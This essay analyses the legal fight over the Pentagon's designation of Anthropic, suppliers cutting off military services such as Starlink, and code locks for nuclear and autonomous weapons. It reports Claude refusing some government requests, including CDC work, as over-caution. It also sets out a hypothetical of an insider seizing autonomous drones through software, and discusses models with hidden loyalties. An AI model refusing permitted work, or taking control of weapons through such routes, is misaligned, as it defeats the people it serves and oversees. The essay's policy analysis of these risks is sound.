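The different wording of the two laws explains why one designation could fail and the other survive. 24tv.ua's *Суд дозволив Пентагону заблокувати Anthropic через обмеження Claude* reports that the majority accepted Lin's reading of § 3252 and her finding that Anthropic had no bad motive. The wording does not explain why the judges disagreed about the Pentagon's motives, since both courts considered the same few days in February and March. Lin was also judging Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on outside business, which look much more like punishment than a decision about the Pentagon's own software does. Even so, it is hard to believe that Hegseth signed two designations on the same day, one in retaliation and the other for purely contractual reasons.

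On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad importance, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that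 the full court would probably take the case, pointing to three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

The ruling's effect is narrower than Hegseth's announcement suggested. Contractors have to remove Anthropic's products from Pentagon work only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

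### What Anthropic could do to a delivered model

In his assessment, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought the military had violated one of the company's limits on use. A supplier able to do this could stop a lawful operation, which would be among the most serious forms of dependence on a supplier.

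The evidence before the Northern District of California did not support him. Anthropic's executives testified in writing that once the company hands over a model to the Pentagon or its main contractor, it cannot access the model, alter it or shut it down. It also cannot see what users type. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores requests for risk, but the monitor cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot read the scores. To change a delivered model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before anyone uses it.

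The government offered no evidence against any of this. Its lawyers eventually told Lin that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern", and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. She answered that many suppliers of defence software could do the same, and that the Pentagon decides whether to install a new version. She also found that the two bans were "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

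Katsas, by contrast, relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude. Mondaq summarises the majority as finding that this training could constrain military operations even if the company could not change the model after delivery. According to RedState, Katsas called it a "certainty" that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works, because the company openly says it trains Claude to refuse some tasks.

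These findings mostly concern different kinds of control. Lin described how little control Anthropic had during operation, and Katsas described the control it exercised before delivery. Suppose an analyst on a classified network asks Claude to search location records and list every American who attended an opposition rally. If the contract forbids the search but Claude's training does not prevent it, Claude produces the list and Anthropic never finds out. If the contract allows the search but the training leads Claude to decline, the analyst gets nothing, even though no one at Anthropic intervenes.

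Anthropic could therefore have signed the "all lawful uses" clause without making Claude any more willing to help the analyst, because signing a contract does not change a model's weights. The government's lawyers made a similar point when they told Lin that Anthropic might alter the model in advance whatever the contract allowed. She took this as a concession that accepting the clause in February would not have prevented the designation. A defence ministry that wants a model without built-in refusals has to put that in the technical specification and then test for it.

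The two courts have not settled whether Claude Gov's training makes it refuse to help with mass surveillance. If it does, the ban on surveillance is more than a contractual limit, and if not, the refusals that Katsas had in mind must concern something else. PJ Media reports that the appeal record describes Claude refusing requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence, and mentions Claude Gov as Anthropic's effort to handle more of this work. Lin discusses in detail one case from 2025, in which the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. These examples are better evidence that early versions of Claude were too cautious for government work than that Claude Gov would fail a commander.

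The Pentagon could have found out which lawful requests Claude Gov would refuse by testing it with those its staff expected to make. A refusal is easy to see, unlike a hidden loyalty, and the developer has usually announced its policy in advance. But in an unexpected war, an officer may need something the testers never tried and have no time to switch to another model. This risk is a better reason for concern than the remote shutdown Michael described, and it applies to every developer's models.

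### Whether a supplier may set limits

The Pentagon's position rests on the principle that publicly accountable officials should control the armed forces, which most people would accept in other settings. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss the chief executive of a private company. If one supplier forbade domestic surveillance, another forbade strikes on cities, and a third refused to help a particular ally, each limit might sound reasonable, but the country's defence policy would depend partly on the moral judgments of three boards of directors. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and his department, "not a tech company".

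This argument is strongest against the arrangement Michael described, in which officers would telephone Anthropic for permission. An officer with a few minutes to act should not have to reach a company's lawyer first. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues more generally that a supplier creates uncertainty for commanders when it reserves control over lawful uses of a system they depend on. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business.

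But if a company may decline the business, it is hard to see why the Pentagon needed to designate Anthropic a security risk when it could have let the contract end. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The government answered that ordinary purchasing rules would not keep Claude out of products that other contractors sell to the military. That is a real problem, because a ministry may not know which models its suppliers use. Lin was not persuaded, because Michael had not mentioned the problem in his assessment and existing rules already seem to restrict subcontractors. The majority in Washington concluded that no milder measure would be enough.

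Anthropic says it knows better than its customers where its product fails. An aircraft maker that says a wing will break under more than ten tonnes is not claiming a veto over air force operations. Amodei described his proposals to Michael in much the same way, saying they came from an understanding of "how these particular models behave" and not from any wish to second-guess the military. This argument is persuasive about autonomous weapons, because whether a language model can tell a soldier from a farmer without human help is a technical question, and in early 2026 the people who had trained Claude were in a good position to answer it.

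The comparison is less convincing for mass surveillance. Amodei's worry that Claude would collect too much is technical, but his worry that the law has not kept up with AI is political, and knowing the model gives him no special authority on that. Anthropic also told the court that dropping the bans would "contradict our deeply held values". A company is entitled to act on its values, as a pacifist firm does when it refuses to make rifles. But the Pentagon can reasonably want to know whether a refusal is a moral objection or a safety warning. It can test a safety warning, as an air force can test the wing, and decide to take the risk, but it cannot test whether a moral objection is correct.

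A third answer is that Congress should decide. It could ban the mass surveillance that worries Anthropic, or set conditions for autonomous weapons, and the same rules would then bind every supplier and every president. This would remove much of the case for limits in private contracts, and an "all lawful uses" clause would rule out more. At present the clause rules out only what the law already forbids, and the Pentagon can change many of the limits on its own conduct, including Directive 3000.09, its rules on autonomous weapons.

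Legislation has its own weaknesses. Congress moves slowly, and the president's own party may control it. The executive's lawyers are also usually the first to apply the law to secret programmes. In this case, Congress made little use of its existing powers. Section 3252 requires the defence secretary to explain to congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered. Hegseth sent six identical letters without this explanation, and Lin's order mentions no request from Congress for more information.

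The two bans mattered less to civilian control in practice than either side suggested. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Yet on the evidence before Lin, Anthropic could not see the military's decisions, let alone block one. For the same reason, the bans offered little protection against a president who wanted to misuse Claude. If his staff had secretly used it to track the opposition, Anthropic could have sued or withheld the next version, but only if someone had told it what was happening. When a model runs on a closed network, the strongest protection is whatever the developer has trained into it, and the D.C. Circuit counted that training against Anthropic.

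### What other developers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide AI to the Pentagon. Judge Lin's order describes the terms only second-hand, through a message in which Amodei told his staff that OpenAI and the Pentagon claimed to have agreed on a "safety layer", which he dismissed as "safety theater". Amodei ran a competing company that had just lost the Pentagon's business, so his description is weak evidence of what the agreement contains.

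If OpenAI's safety layer can block requests, it might constrain the military more than Anthropic's bans did. Under a contractual ban, the analyst in the earlier example could still run the search and face any consequences later, but a filter could block it. If the Pentagon could change the filter's settings, the filter would protect the public only from misuse by people without access to those settings. OpenAI would have more operational control than Anthropic had over Claude Gov if it could change the settings itself.

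Anthropic's refusal lost it a customer but probably did little to prevent the uses of AI it objected to, because another supplier was ready. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity. A few dozen employees could have considerable influence if they train the models, but their employers had reasons to stay out of the dispute. Anthropic estimated that the full set of government measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A smaller company facing a loss that large might accept the government's terms before the deadline, in which case the public would never hear that it had objected.

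The government did not break with Anthropic completely. In April, while the Pentagon was defending both designations in court, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos. According to press reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos at about the same time. This suggests that officials found the technology too useful to give up. The Pentagon had also allowed itself 180 days to remove Claude, a rough indication of how long it expected to need to replace a supplier whose models it had used for about two years.

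Anthropic did not cut off service during that time, and Amodei had offered an orderly transition. The dispute is therefore a test of what a government can do to a supplier that objects openly but keeps working. A supplier that stopped service during an operation, or that had kept access to the models it had delivered, would put the armed forces under much greater pressure.

The government never carried out its other threat, to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided how far the Act reaches. The Act might well require Anthropic to deliver copies of a model it already sells. Making the company train a new version without the refusals would be harder, because that takes months of skilled work, and the Pentagon would have trouble telling whether engineers who opposed the order were doing it badly on purpose. Officials could instead demand the weights and have their own staff retrain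 the model, but they would then have to judge for themselves whether a version of Claude that Anthropic had never tested was safe to use.

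## What happened when suppliers or allies withheld military services

Anthropic kept serving the Pentagon throughout their dispute, so that case doesn't show how losing a service affects an armed force. Other companies and governments have cut off services, sometimes in the middle of a battle. The best-documented cases involve Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Both armies in the war in Ukraine have used Starlink, and both have lost some or all of their access to it.

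### Crimea and Kherson in 2022

Ukraine asked Musk for Starlink two days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and he switched it on within hours. Ukrainian units soon relied on it to talk to headquarters, watch drone video and aim long-range artillery. That September, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Insurance Journal (2025), Ukraine wanted coverage for an attack on Russian ships in the Crimean port of Sevastopol. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, wrote that Musk had ordered Starlink to disable coverage there because he feared nuclear retaliation. Musk answered that Crimea had never had coverage and that he had refused a request to provide it. Isaacson later conceded that his account was flawed.

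If Musk's account is right, he declined to extend a service rather than withdrawing one. An army can cope with that more easily, because officers who know where coverage ends can plan around the gap. But a private citizen still decided whether a country at war could use the network for an attack, and Fortune (2023) reported that several American senators wanted to know why a government official had not made that decision.

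Reuters described a second incident from about the same time, in which SpaceX did take coverage away. Three people familiar with the order said that around 30 September Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas Russia had seized, including parts of Kherson and Donetsk. At least a hundred terminals lost their connection while Ukrainian troops were advancing. The troops immediately lost their drone video, and artillery crews struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official blamed the outage for a failed attempt to surround a Russian position at Beryslav. Ukraine later retook both Beryslav and the city of Kherson, so the cut seems to have delayed the counteroffensive without defeating it.

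The evidence for the outage is stronger than the evidence about its cause. Reuters spoke to people who had lost their connection near the front, although one remembered an outage of several hours and another of several days. It relied on unnamed sources for its claim that Musk ordered the outage. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but identified no error.

The troops could not tell whether an outage was caused by a fault, sabotage or a supplier's decision. In July 2025 an internal software problem took Starlink down around the world, and a Ukrainian commander reported that it was down along the entire front for about two and a half hours. To a soldier whose terminal had stopped working, this would have looked much the same as the outage at Kherson. A supplier can therefore withhold a service for some time before its customer knows that the outage is deliberate.

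### Blocking the Russian army's terminals

Starlink has never officially been on sale in Russia, but Russian troops got terminals through third countries (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). By the end of 2025 they were mounting them on attack drones. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, then arranged with SpaceX to create a whitelist of approved terminals. From the start of February 2026, any terminal in Ukraine not on the list stopped working. Elon Musk wrote that the steps against unauthorised Russian use seemed to have worked and added, "Let us know if more needs to be done" (TechSpot, 2026).

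After losing Starlink access, Russian units fell back on radios and wires, which Ukraine could exploit more easily, according to B2B News' *Russian forces lose Starlink access* (2026). The Institute for the Study of War (2026) judged that the block was already making it harder for Russia to hit Ukrainian supply lines. Within days, a source in Ukraine's General Staff claimed that Russian assaults had declined in some areas, as bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026) reported. Ukraine then retook more than 200 square kilometres in less than a week, which The Insider's *No connection* calls its most successful offensive since the summer of 2023.

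Russia's defence ministry said after two weeks that the block had not reduced the intensity or effectiveness of its drone operations. This claim outraged pro-Russian war bloggers, some of whom had already complained of massive outages, blue News (2026) reports. The complaints are better evidence than either government's statements, because they embarrassed the bloggers' own side. But they do not prove that the block caused Ukraine's advance, which also needed troops, ammunition and a plan.

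In this case the force's enemy made the request, through a civilian minister, and a company carried it out. The whitelist disabled one army's terminals while the other army's kept working. It could also serve civilian control within Ukraine, since a minister could presumably ask SpaceX to remove a mutinous brigade's terminals from the list. But civilians had to register as well, so a government that wanted to silence a newspaper or an opposition party could make the same request.

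### A speed limit for Ukraine's drones

To hinder Russian drones, SpaceX also disconnected terminals that moved too fast. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) explains that Ukrainian drones escaped the first speed limits, in early 2026, because they had access to Starshield, the military version of Starlink, which SpaceX provides mainly under Pentagon contracts. On 14 October, Ukrainian drones also began to lose their connections whenever they flew faster than 160 kilometres per hour. The limit fell to between 60 and 80 the next day and rose again the day after.

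Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk shifts the blame for throttling Starshield in Ukraine* reports that drones that lost contact drifted until they crashed. One commander's unit lost drones worth more than $1 million on the first night. *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) cites an open-source intelligence project's count, in which recorded hits on Russian equipment that day were 71 percent below the previous month's average. This drop is consistent with what the drone crews described, though a single day's count can fall for other reasons, such as bad weather.

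A lower speed makes drones less effective even when the connection holds. A drone flying to a target 120 kilometres away takes 45 minutes at 160 kilometres per hour and 90 minutes at 80, which gives Russian gunners twice as long to shoot it down. The problem is worse for interceptors, which have to catch Russian jet-powered drones that can reach 1,000 kilometres per hour (The Straits Times, *Zelensky says no 'clear' reason given for new Starshield curbs*).

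Full service returned on 24 October, but by the second week of November the 160 limit was back along the front line and over Russian-occupied territory, and it was still in force on 2 December. Ukraine has adapted without finding a full replacement. Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on* reports that crews fly more slowly, often need more drones to hit each target, and have given up some missions. Short-range drones are less affected because most use ordinary radio or fibre-optic cable. ČT24's *Omezení „Hvězdného štítu” Ukrajině odhalilo zranitelnost moderních armád* reports that Ukraine has successfully tested its own guidance system and is working on satellites. By 1 December, seven weeks after the first limit, Ukraine was finding ways around the restrictions and its NATO allies wanted their own satellite systems, according to Tucker and Lawrence's *Ukraine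 is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* (2026).

Nobody has admitted ordering the limit on Ukraine's Starshield service. Two American officials and one Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House and that Pentagon leaders received a message to slow the service, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*. Musk said that the US government owns and controls Starshield, so any limit is up to the military and ultimately the president. Trump told reporters that "it wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon", according to Cybernews' *Who cut Ukraine's Starshield access, disrupting drone defense?* Mint reported that Musk ordered the October limits and that Trump asked him to lift them. When the limit returned in November, SpaceX denied that anything had changed, according to The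 Vanguard USA's *Zelensky Says Starshield Limits Are Back; SpaceX Denies It* (2026).

The account most damaging to the Pentagon comes from an American government source quoted by Hindustan Times. The source says the October decision bypassed the department, which got the service partly restored only after sending SpaceX a notice of non-compliance. This is hard to reconcile with Reuters' report of a message to Pentagon leaders, unless they were being informed of a decision already made. Somebody in the White House may have asked SpaceX informally and left the company to work out the details. SpaceX may also have had a commercial motive. The Azerbaijani site Minval Politika, summarising reporting by The Atlantic, says that SpaceX offered the Pentagon a much more expensive contract during the outages.

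This confusion matters as much for civilian control in the United States as it does for Ukraine, because Congress can question an official about a bad decision only if it can find out who made it. After 2022, a contract between SpaceX and the Pentagon seemed a good way to address the concerns of senators who did not want Musk to make such decisions alone, and the Pentagon signed one in 2023. The contract gave officials something to enforce, but when the service slowed down, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said, "We cannot direct a private company", while Musk said that the president was in charge.

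The limit may also have been ineffective. Trump had been pressing Ukraine to stop bombing Russian oil refineries, blaming the attacks for high energy prices before the midterm elections. But Ukraine does not use Starlink for those long-range attacks, and the service does not work over Russian territory. If the aim was to protect the refineries, whoever imposed the limit could only punish Ukraine for the attacks by harming it elsewhere. The Straits Times' *Zelensky says Starshield speed limited again, hampering Ukraine’s defences* reports that Ukraine kept attacking.

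### Intelligence and cloud storage

In March 2025 the American government abruptly cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine. TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* links this decision to new European worries about American weapons. Unlike with the Starshield limits, people did not have to guess which country or company was responsible. Because weapons and intelligence stopped together, it is hard to tell from this episode what losing intelligence alone would do. An army without an ally's satellite pictures still has its own scouts and drones, but it will usually find fewer targets far behind the front and get less warning of attacks.

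An ally that shares intelligence has some influence over what the receiving army attacks. If the ally passes on the coordinates of ammunition depots but never those of refineries, the army will probably hit more depots and fewer refineries. This influence is weak, because the army's own commanders still choose which of the supplied targets to attack and can add targets they find themselves.

Washington can also withhold one service while continuing another. UA.News' *Sybiga poinformował o ograniczeniu prędkości sieci Starlink na Ukrainie* reports that on 2 December 2026, while the Starshield limit was still in place, Ukraine's foreign minister said American intelligence was arriving without delay.

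Microsoft's withdrawal of services from an Israeli military unit shows that a supplier may achieve little when its customer has time to prepare. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls collected through mass surveillance. Nine days later Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review, noting that its terms of service forbid such use. In September Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's cloud storage and AI services.

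By then, the Israeli military's Unit 8200 had apparently moved the recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre, within days of the August article, according to a summary of The Guardian's reporting by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, though neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to The Guardian. The surveillance probably continued without Microsoft's involvement.

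A company that acted faster might have done better, but it would have needed to know what the unit was doing. Smith, Microsoft's vice-chair and president, said the company does not look at customers' content in such investigations. Microsoft examined its own accounts, documents and messages, and he acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information the company could not see. Anthropic similarly could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude. Microsoft, however, could still close the unit's accounts once somebody else told it about the misuse.

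### Grounding an F-35 slowly

The F-35 is an American stealth fighter that many of America's allies fly. In March 2025, while two allies were publicly reconsidering which fighters to buy, the Pentagon office that runs the programme declared that "there is no kill switch", as Breaking Defense reported. Belgium's chief of defence had already said he had no indication that anyone could remotely disable the jets, and the Swiss defence department said it was impossible. TWZ also found no evidence of a kill switch, but argues that the United States doesn't need one because any F-35 fleet would soon become unusable without American support.

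The most obvious dependence is on spare parts and repairs. Manufacturers keep key data rights, which limit the repairs other countries can do. Many electronic components are sealed, and customers must send them to approved facilities for maintenance. In an invented example, an air force has 40 working jets, and each week 3 percent of those still working develop a fault that only an American part can fix. Without those parts, about 18 would still fly after half a year. Mechanics could keep a few more flying by taking parts from the broken ones.

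The jets that still flew would also be more vulnerable, because an out-of-date mission data file might get a pilot killed. Staff load this file before a mission using an American-designed computer network. It includes information about enemy air defences, which the aircraft uses to identify threats and plot the route where radar is least likely to detect it. An American unit helps foreign customers program the files, and American policy forbids most of these customers to run independent tests outside the United States. Britain asked for its own laboratory to reprogram the jets, but the United States refused in 2009.

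Israel negotiated better terms for its F-35s than other foreign buyers did. According to TWZ, it is the only foreign operator that can fly the aircraft without the American network, install its own software and carry out the heaviest maintenance itself. It still needs foreign spare parts, so the United States could probably wear down its fleet in a long dispute, but would have much less influence over an imminent mission. Israel flies a version of the same aircraft, so most of the other operators' dependence comes from the contracts they accepted rather than the technology.

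The United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019, mainly because Turkey had bought Russian air defence missiles, and blocked delivery of jets Turkey had already paid for. Turkey's own stealth fighter first flew in 2024. Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at the Royal United Services Institute in London, estimates that Britain would need about a decade to replace the F-35. However, he doubts that mission data should be an air force's main worry if it also depends on the United States for targeting, communications and munitions. Losing all of these together would do far more damage than a kill switch in one type of aircraft.

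### Stopping and bargaining

| Case | Who decided | How soon the force felt it | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimea, 2022 | Musk, by his own account | Before the attack | No existing service to replace |
| Kherson, 2022 | Musk, according to Reuters | At once | None before coverage returned |
| Russian terminals, 2026 | Ukraine's defence minister and SpaceX | Within days | Radios and wires, which worked less well |
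| Starshield in Ukraine, 2026 | SpaceX or someone in the White House | Overnight | Partial, after about seven weeks |
| Intelligence for Ukraine, 2025 | US government | Hard to separate from the loss of weapons | Its own scouts and drones, in part |
| Israeli cloud storage, 2025 | Microsoft | Little sign of an effect | Other storage, apparently within days |
| Turkey's F-35s, 2019 | US government, with partners' support | Before delivery | Its own fighter, which first flew after five years |

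No supplier or ally in these cases made a force carry out an attack. Losing SpaceX's network could leave a Ukrainian drone without a pilot, but there is no report of anyone at SpaceX piloting one. This is reasonable evidence that controlling a link or a data centre falls well short of controlling the forces that use it. It is weaker evidence about data, because an ally could quietly leave some targets out of the intelligence it shares, and that would be much harder to detect than a loss of satellite service.

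How quickly the loss of a service takes effect matters more than whether a company or a government withholds it. The loss of Starshield took effect overnight, while a loss of F-35 parts would probably take months. Advance notice also changes the outcome. Unit 8200 apparently moved its recordings while Microsoft was still investigating, but the Ukrainian crews learned of the speed limit when their drones stopped responding.

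An ally or supplier that can withhold a military service can also use that power to influence policy indirectly. Suppose an ally tells a president that it will restore his army's satellite service when he calls off a particular offensive. The president may agree, and his generals will then carry out a decision he would not otherwise have made. But he can also refuse and accept the consequences, as Ukraine seems to have done over the refineries. This differs from an outsider commanding the country's weapons because the elected government still gives the order. How much freedom that government has depends on how long its army can fight without the service.

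The power to cut off some forces but not others is more dangerous within a single country. A plotter with 300 loyal soldiers might be able to disconnect every other unit from the army's network while keeping his own men connected. The other units could still march on the capital, but they would struggle to coordinate or to learn which side was winning. The closest evidence is Ukraine's advance in February, when its terminals worked and the Russian army's did not. The plotter's own soldiers would be enough to act while everyone else was confused, so he would not need the power to direct the whole army.

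### If weapons take orders only through software

In all these cases people still chose the targets. Pilots flew the Ukrainian drones, for instance, and analysts used the Israeli recordings. If future weapons are fully autonomous and accept orders only through software, whoever controls that software might be able to direct the force without persuading any pilot or gunner.

Dependence on Starlink may push armies towards more autonomous drones. Kuragina argues that Ukraine's most realistic alternative to Starlink is to combine such drones with several communication channels. A drone that can find its own target can fly part of its route without SpaceX's satellites, which reduces Musk's power to stop it. But its behaviour then depends more on whoever writes and updates its software, which could give another supplier some power to direct it.

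Suppose a country keeps 1,000 autonomous drones in containers around its capital, and an engineer at the company that maintains their software wants to use them to attack the parliament. The drones would have to accept his order as genuine and complete the mission without a human pilot. He would need a working link to them, or instructions he had hidden in an earlier update. Soldiers would have to have no manual control that could override the software. He would also need to know the city well enough to choose targets that served his plan. Few current weapons would meet all these conditions.

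The drones would also have to be ready. Today soldiers charge the batteries, fit the warheads and open the containers, though they might do this without knowing of the plan, like South Korea's drone crews. If the army kept only 50 of its 1,000 drones charged and armed, controlling the software would give the engineer at most 50 drones that night.

Finally, people near the drones might be unable to stop them in time. A guard who hears motors starting in a locked container can leave it locked, and a technician can remove the batteries from drones that have not yet launched. But if all 50 launch within two minutes and the nearest guard is ten minutes away, physical custody gives no protection. A country at peace could store the warheads in a separate building, guarded by soldiers who do not answer to the people running the software. Ukraine could not do this with the interceptors that defend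 its cities, because it may need them within minutes. The countries that most need weapons kept ready would therefore be the most vulnerable to whoever controls their software.

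## Codes, keys and shared authorisation

A country that has to keep weapons ready can still make them useless to anyone without the right code. The United States has locked nuclear weapons since the 1960s with a device called a permissive action link. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, the device prevents anyone from arming or launching a weapon until they enter a prescribed code. A similar lock on a drone could prevent an attack until several people approved it, even if the drone needed no human help to carry it out.

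### Why Kennedy ordered the locks

By the early 1960s the United States had spread nuclear weapons among NATO forces in Europe, and allied crews would have delivered some of them in a war. American inspectors reportedly found an allied aircraft carrying working bombs, with its pilot in the cockpit and one young American with a carbine guarding it. If the pilot had taken off without permission, the guard could have done little except shoot.

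President Kennedy ordered locks for all these weapons, including those of American units, in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, wrote in a memo that locks might stop a single deranged person, meet the legal and political requirements of American control, prevent American or allied troops from using the weapons without permission in a crisis, or keep a weapon useless after an organised group had seized it. Wiesner thought the available locks would probably be decisive against a deranged individual and would deter disobedient troops. Fully protecting a seized weapon would require a mechanism to make it destroy itself if someone tampered with it.

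In outline, such a lock interrupts a circuit that the weapon needs for arming and completes it only when it receives the right code. A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities, so a thief trying one every five seconds could test them all in about 14 hours. Designers later made locks that disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. If a lock allows ten attempts, the thief has a one in a thousand chance of guessing the code. A thief might try to bypass the lock instead, so some American weapons have a system that damages critical components when it senses an intruder.

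The protection also depends on who holds the code. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold it, down to the American officer guarding the weapon. If that officer has the code, the weapon is as ready as it would be without the lock, but the lock does nothing to restrain him. If only a distant headquarters has it, he cannot act alone, but the weapon is useless when the code doesn't reach him.

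Nuclear weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it, and never otherwise. Almost any measure that serves one of these aims makes the other harder to achieve, a problem the political scientist Peter Feaver called the "always/never" dilemma (Lewis and Tertrais, *Pressing the Button*, 2019).

Armed forces also use a two-person rule, under which nobody works on a nuclear weapon alone. In the American version, each person must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong or unauthorised. Other countries may give two people half a code each, or send separate orders to the units that hold the launchers and those that hold the warheads.

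### The dispute over eight zeros

Bruce Blair, a launch officer for America's Minuteman nuclear missiles in the 1970s, said that for years the code that unlocked them was 00000000. The Pentagon denied this when the House Armed Services Committee asked about it, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) replied with quotations from the Air Force's manuals. The 1973 manual says that the code switches in the underground launch centres "will be set at 00000000" under normal conditions. Its launch checklist has no step for entering a different number. By March 1978 a new checklist included a step for entering an unlock code, which crews would receive from outside. Blair complains that the Air Force's reply to Congress left out this change.

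The evidence favours Blair on the point that matters most for control, which is that the code, whatever its digits were, had been in the same room as the launch crew. He quotes the official 1977 history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, as saying that the command had to end each launch centre's "independent launch capability by removing the launch enable code". Launching still required two officers to cooperate, but the lock gave almost no protection against two officers acting together.

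Robert McNamara, the former defence secretary who had wanted the locks, apparently did not know about the zeros. *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence* quotes an earlier account by Blair, in which McNamara says that he personally saw to the installation of the locks and considered them essential. On hearing about the zeros, he asks who authorised them. Blair is the only source for the conversation, but McNamara could easily have been unaware, because a minister who asked whether the missiles had locks would have been told truthfully that they did.

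Strategic Air Command made the 1977 change because it wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, and proposed to let one of the two officers on duty sleep. (Blair says they had been sleeping on duty all along.) Letting one officer sleep weakened the two-person rule, so the command moved the code out of the room to compensate. A force that replaces soldiers with machines has the same reason to strengthen its locks. Today the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command supply the codes, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*.

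### What a lock cannot do about a president

These locks keep the launch decision with the president. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule him, according to the Congressional Research Service. He identifies himself with codes that he carries, and the launch crews then receive their own codes. The system will deliver his order quickly even if he has gone mad or wants to start a war for his own benefit.

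Richard Nixon's defence secretary, James Schlesinger, tried to add a check by saying that launch orders should go through him or the secretary of state first. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Launch Authority* (2017) points out that he had no legal authority to do this. Officers can question whether an order is lawful, but the Congressional Research Service expects such questions to lead more often to discussion and a changed order than to a refusal.

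Lewis and Tertrais distinguish authority from ability. The president has the authority to launch a missile but needs the crew to physically do it, and the crew has no authority of its own. A lock keeps the crew from launching without him. To restrain the president as well, a country would have to divide the authority to launch, and it could then use a lock to enforce the division.

Sharing launch authority might require less constitutional change than it seems to. The US president's sole authority rests largely on a policy tradition that the National Security Council wrote down in 1948, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*. Britain, India, Pakistan and Israel all expect some collective discussion before a launch, even where the prime minister could legally decide alone. Lewis and Tertrais found no evidence that enemies take such countries' threats less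 seriously.

### Five locks for autonomous weapons

Robots and drones could have similar locks. The simplest would require a signed order, which a drone would check much as it checks the signature on a software update. The order might allow 20 drones to attack vehicles in a particular valley before noon. If a plotter changed the valley to the capital, the signature would no longer be valid. Each order would also need an expiry time or a serial number, so that nobody could record a genuine one and send it again a month later.

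A time limit makes permission to use a weapon lapse unless somebody renews it, so a government could disarm a mutinous unit by not renewing it. A geographic limit keeps a weapon from attacking outside a fixed area. This works without a radio link, but it depends on the weapon's reading of its own position, which an enemy may be able to falsify with fake navigation signals.

Locks can also protect the software. A drone could reject any update that the contractor, the armed service and an independent test office had not all signed. An engineer with the contractor's key could then not take over the fleet alone. But all three would have to inspect the update separately, because if the service and the test office signed whatever the contractor sent, the engineer would still need only the contractor's key.

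A chip could refuse to run any AI model that was not on an approved list. It would compute a digital fingerprint, or hash, from the model's weights and compare it with those on the list. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. Forethought recommends taking such a fingerprint immediately after training and storing it in several safe places, so that people can later check whether anyone has altered the model. A chip that enforced the check would also stop an altered model from running. But a model that had acquired a hidden loyalty during training would still pass, since the fingerprint shows only that the weights have not changed since it was taken.

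| Lock | Status in 2025 and 2026 | Communications it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Coded or signed orders | Nuclear forces use coded orders; joint signatures for autonomous weapons are a proposal | A link to deliver each order |
| Time limits | Pentagon policy requires autonomous weapons to stop or ask for instructions outside their limits; renewal by outside key-holders is a proposal | None to expire, a link to renew |
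| Geographic limits | Pentagon policy requires them, as with time limits | None, but the weapon needs reliable navigation |
| Several signatures on updates | A proposal; several officials already review some new autonomous weapons | A link when the update arrives |
| Chips that run only approved models | A proposal for weapons; many phones and computers check their start-up software in a similar way | A link to change the list |

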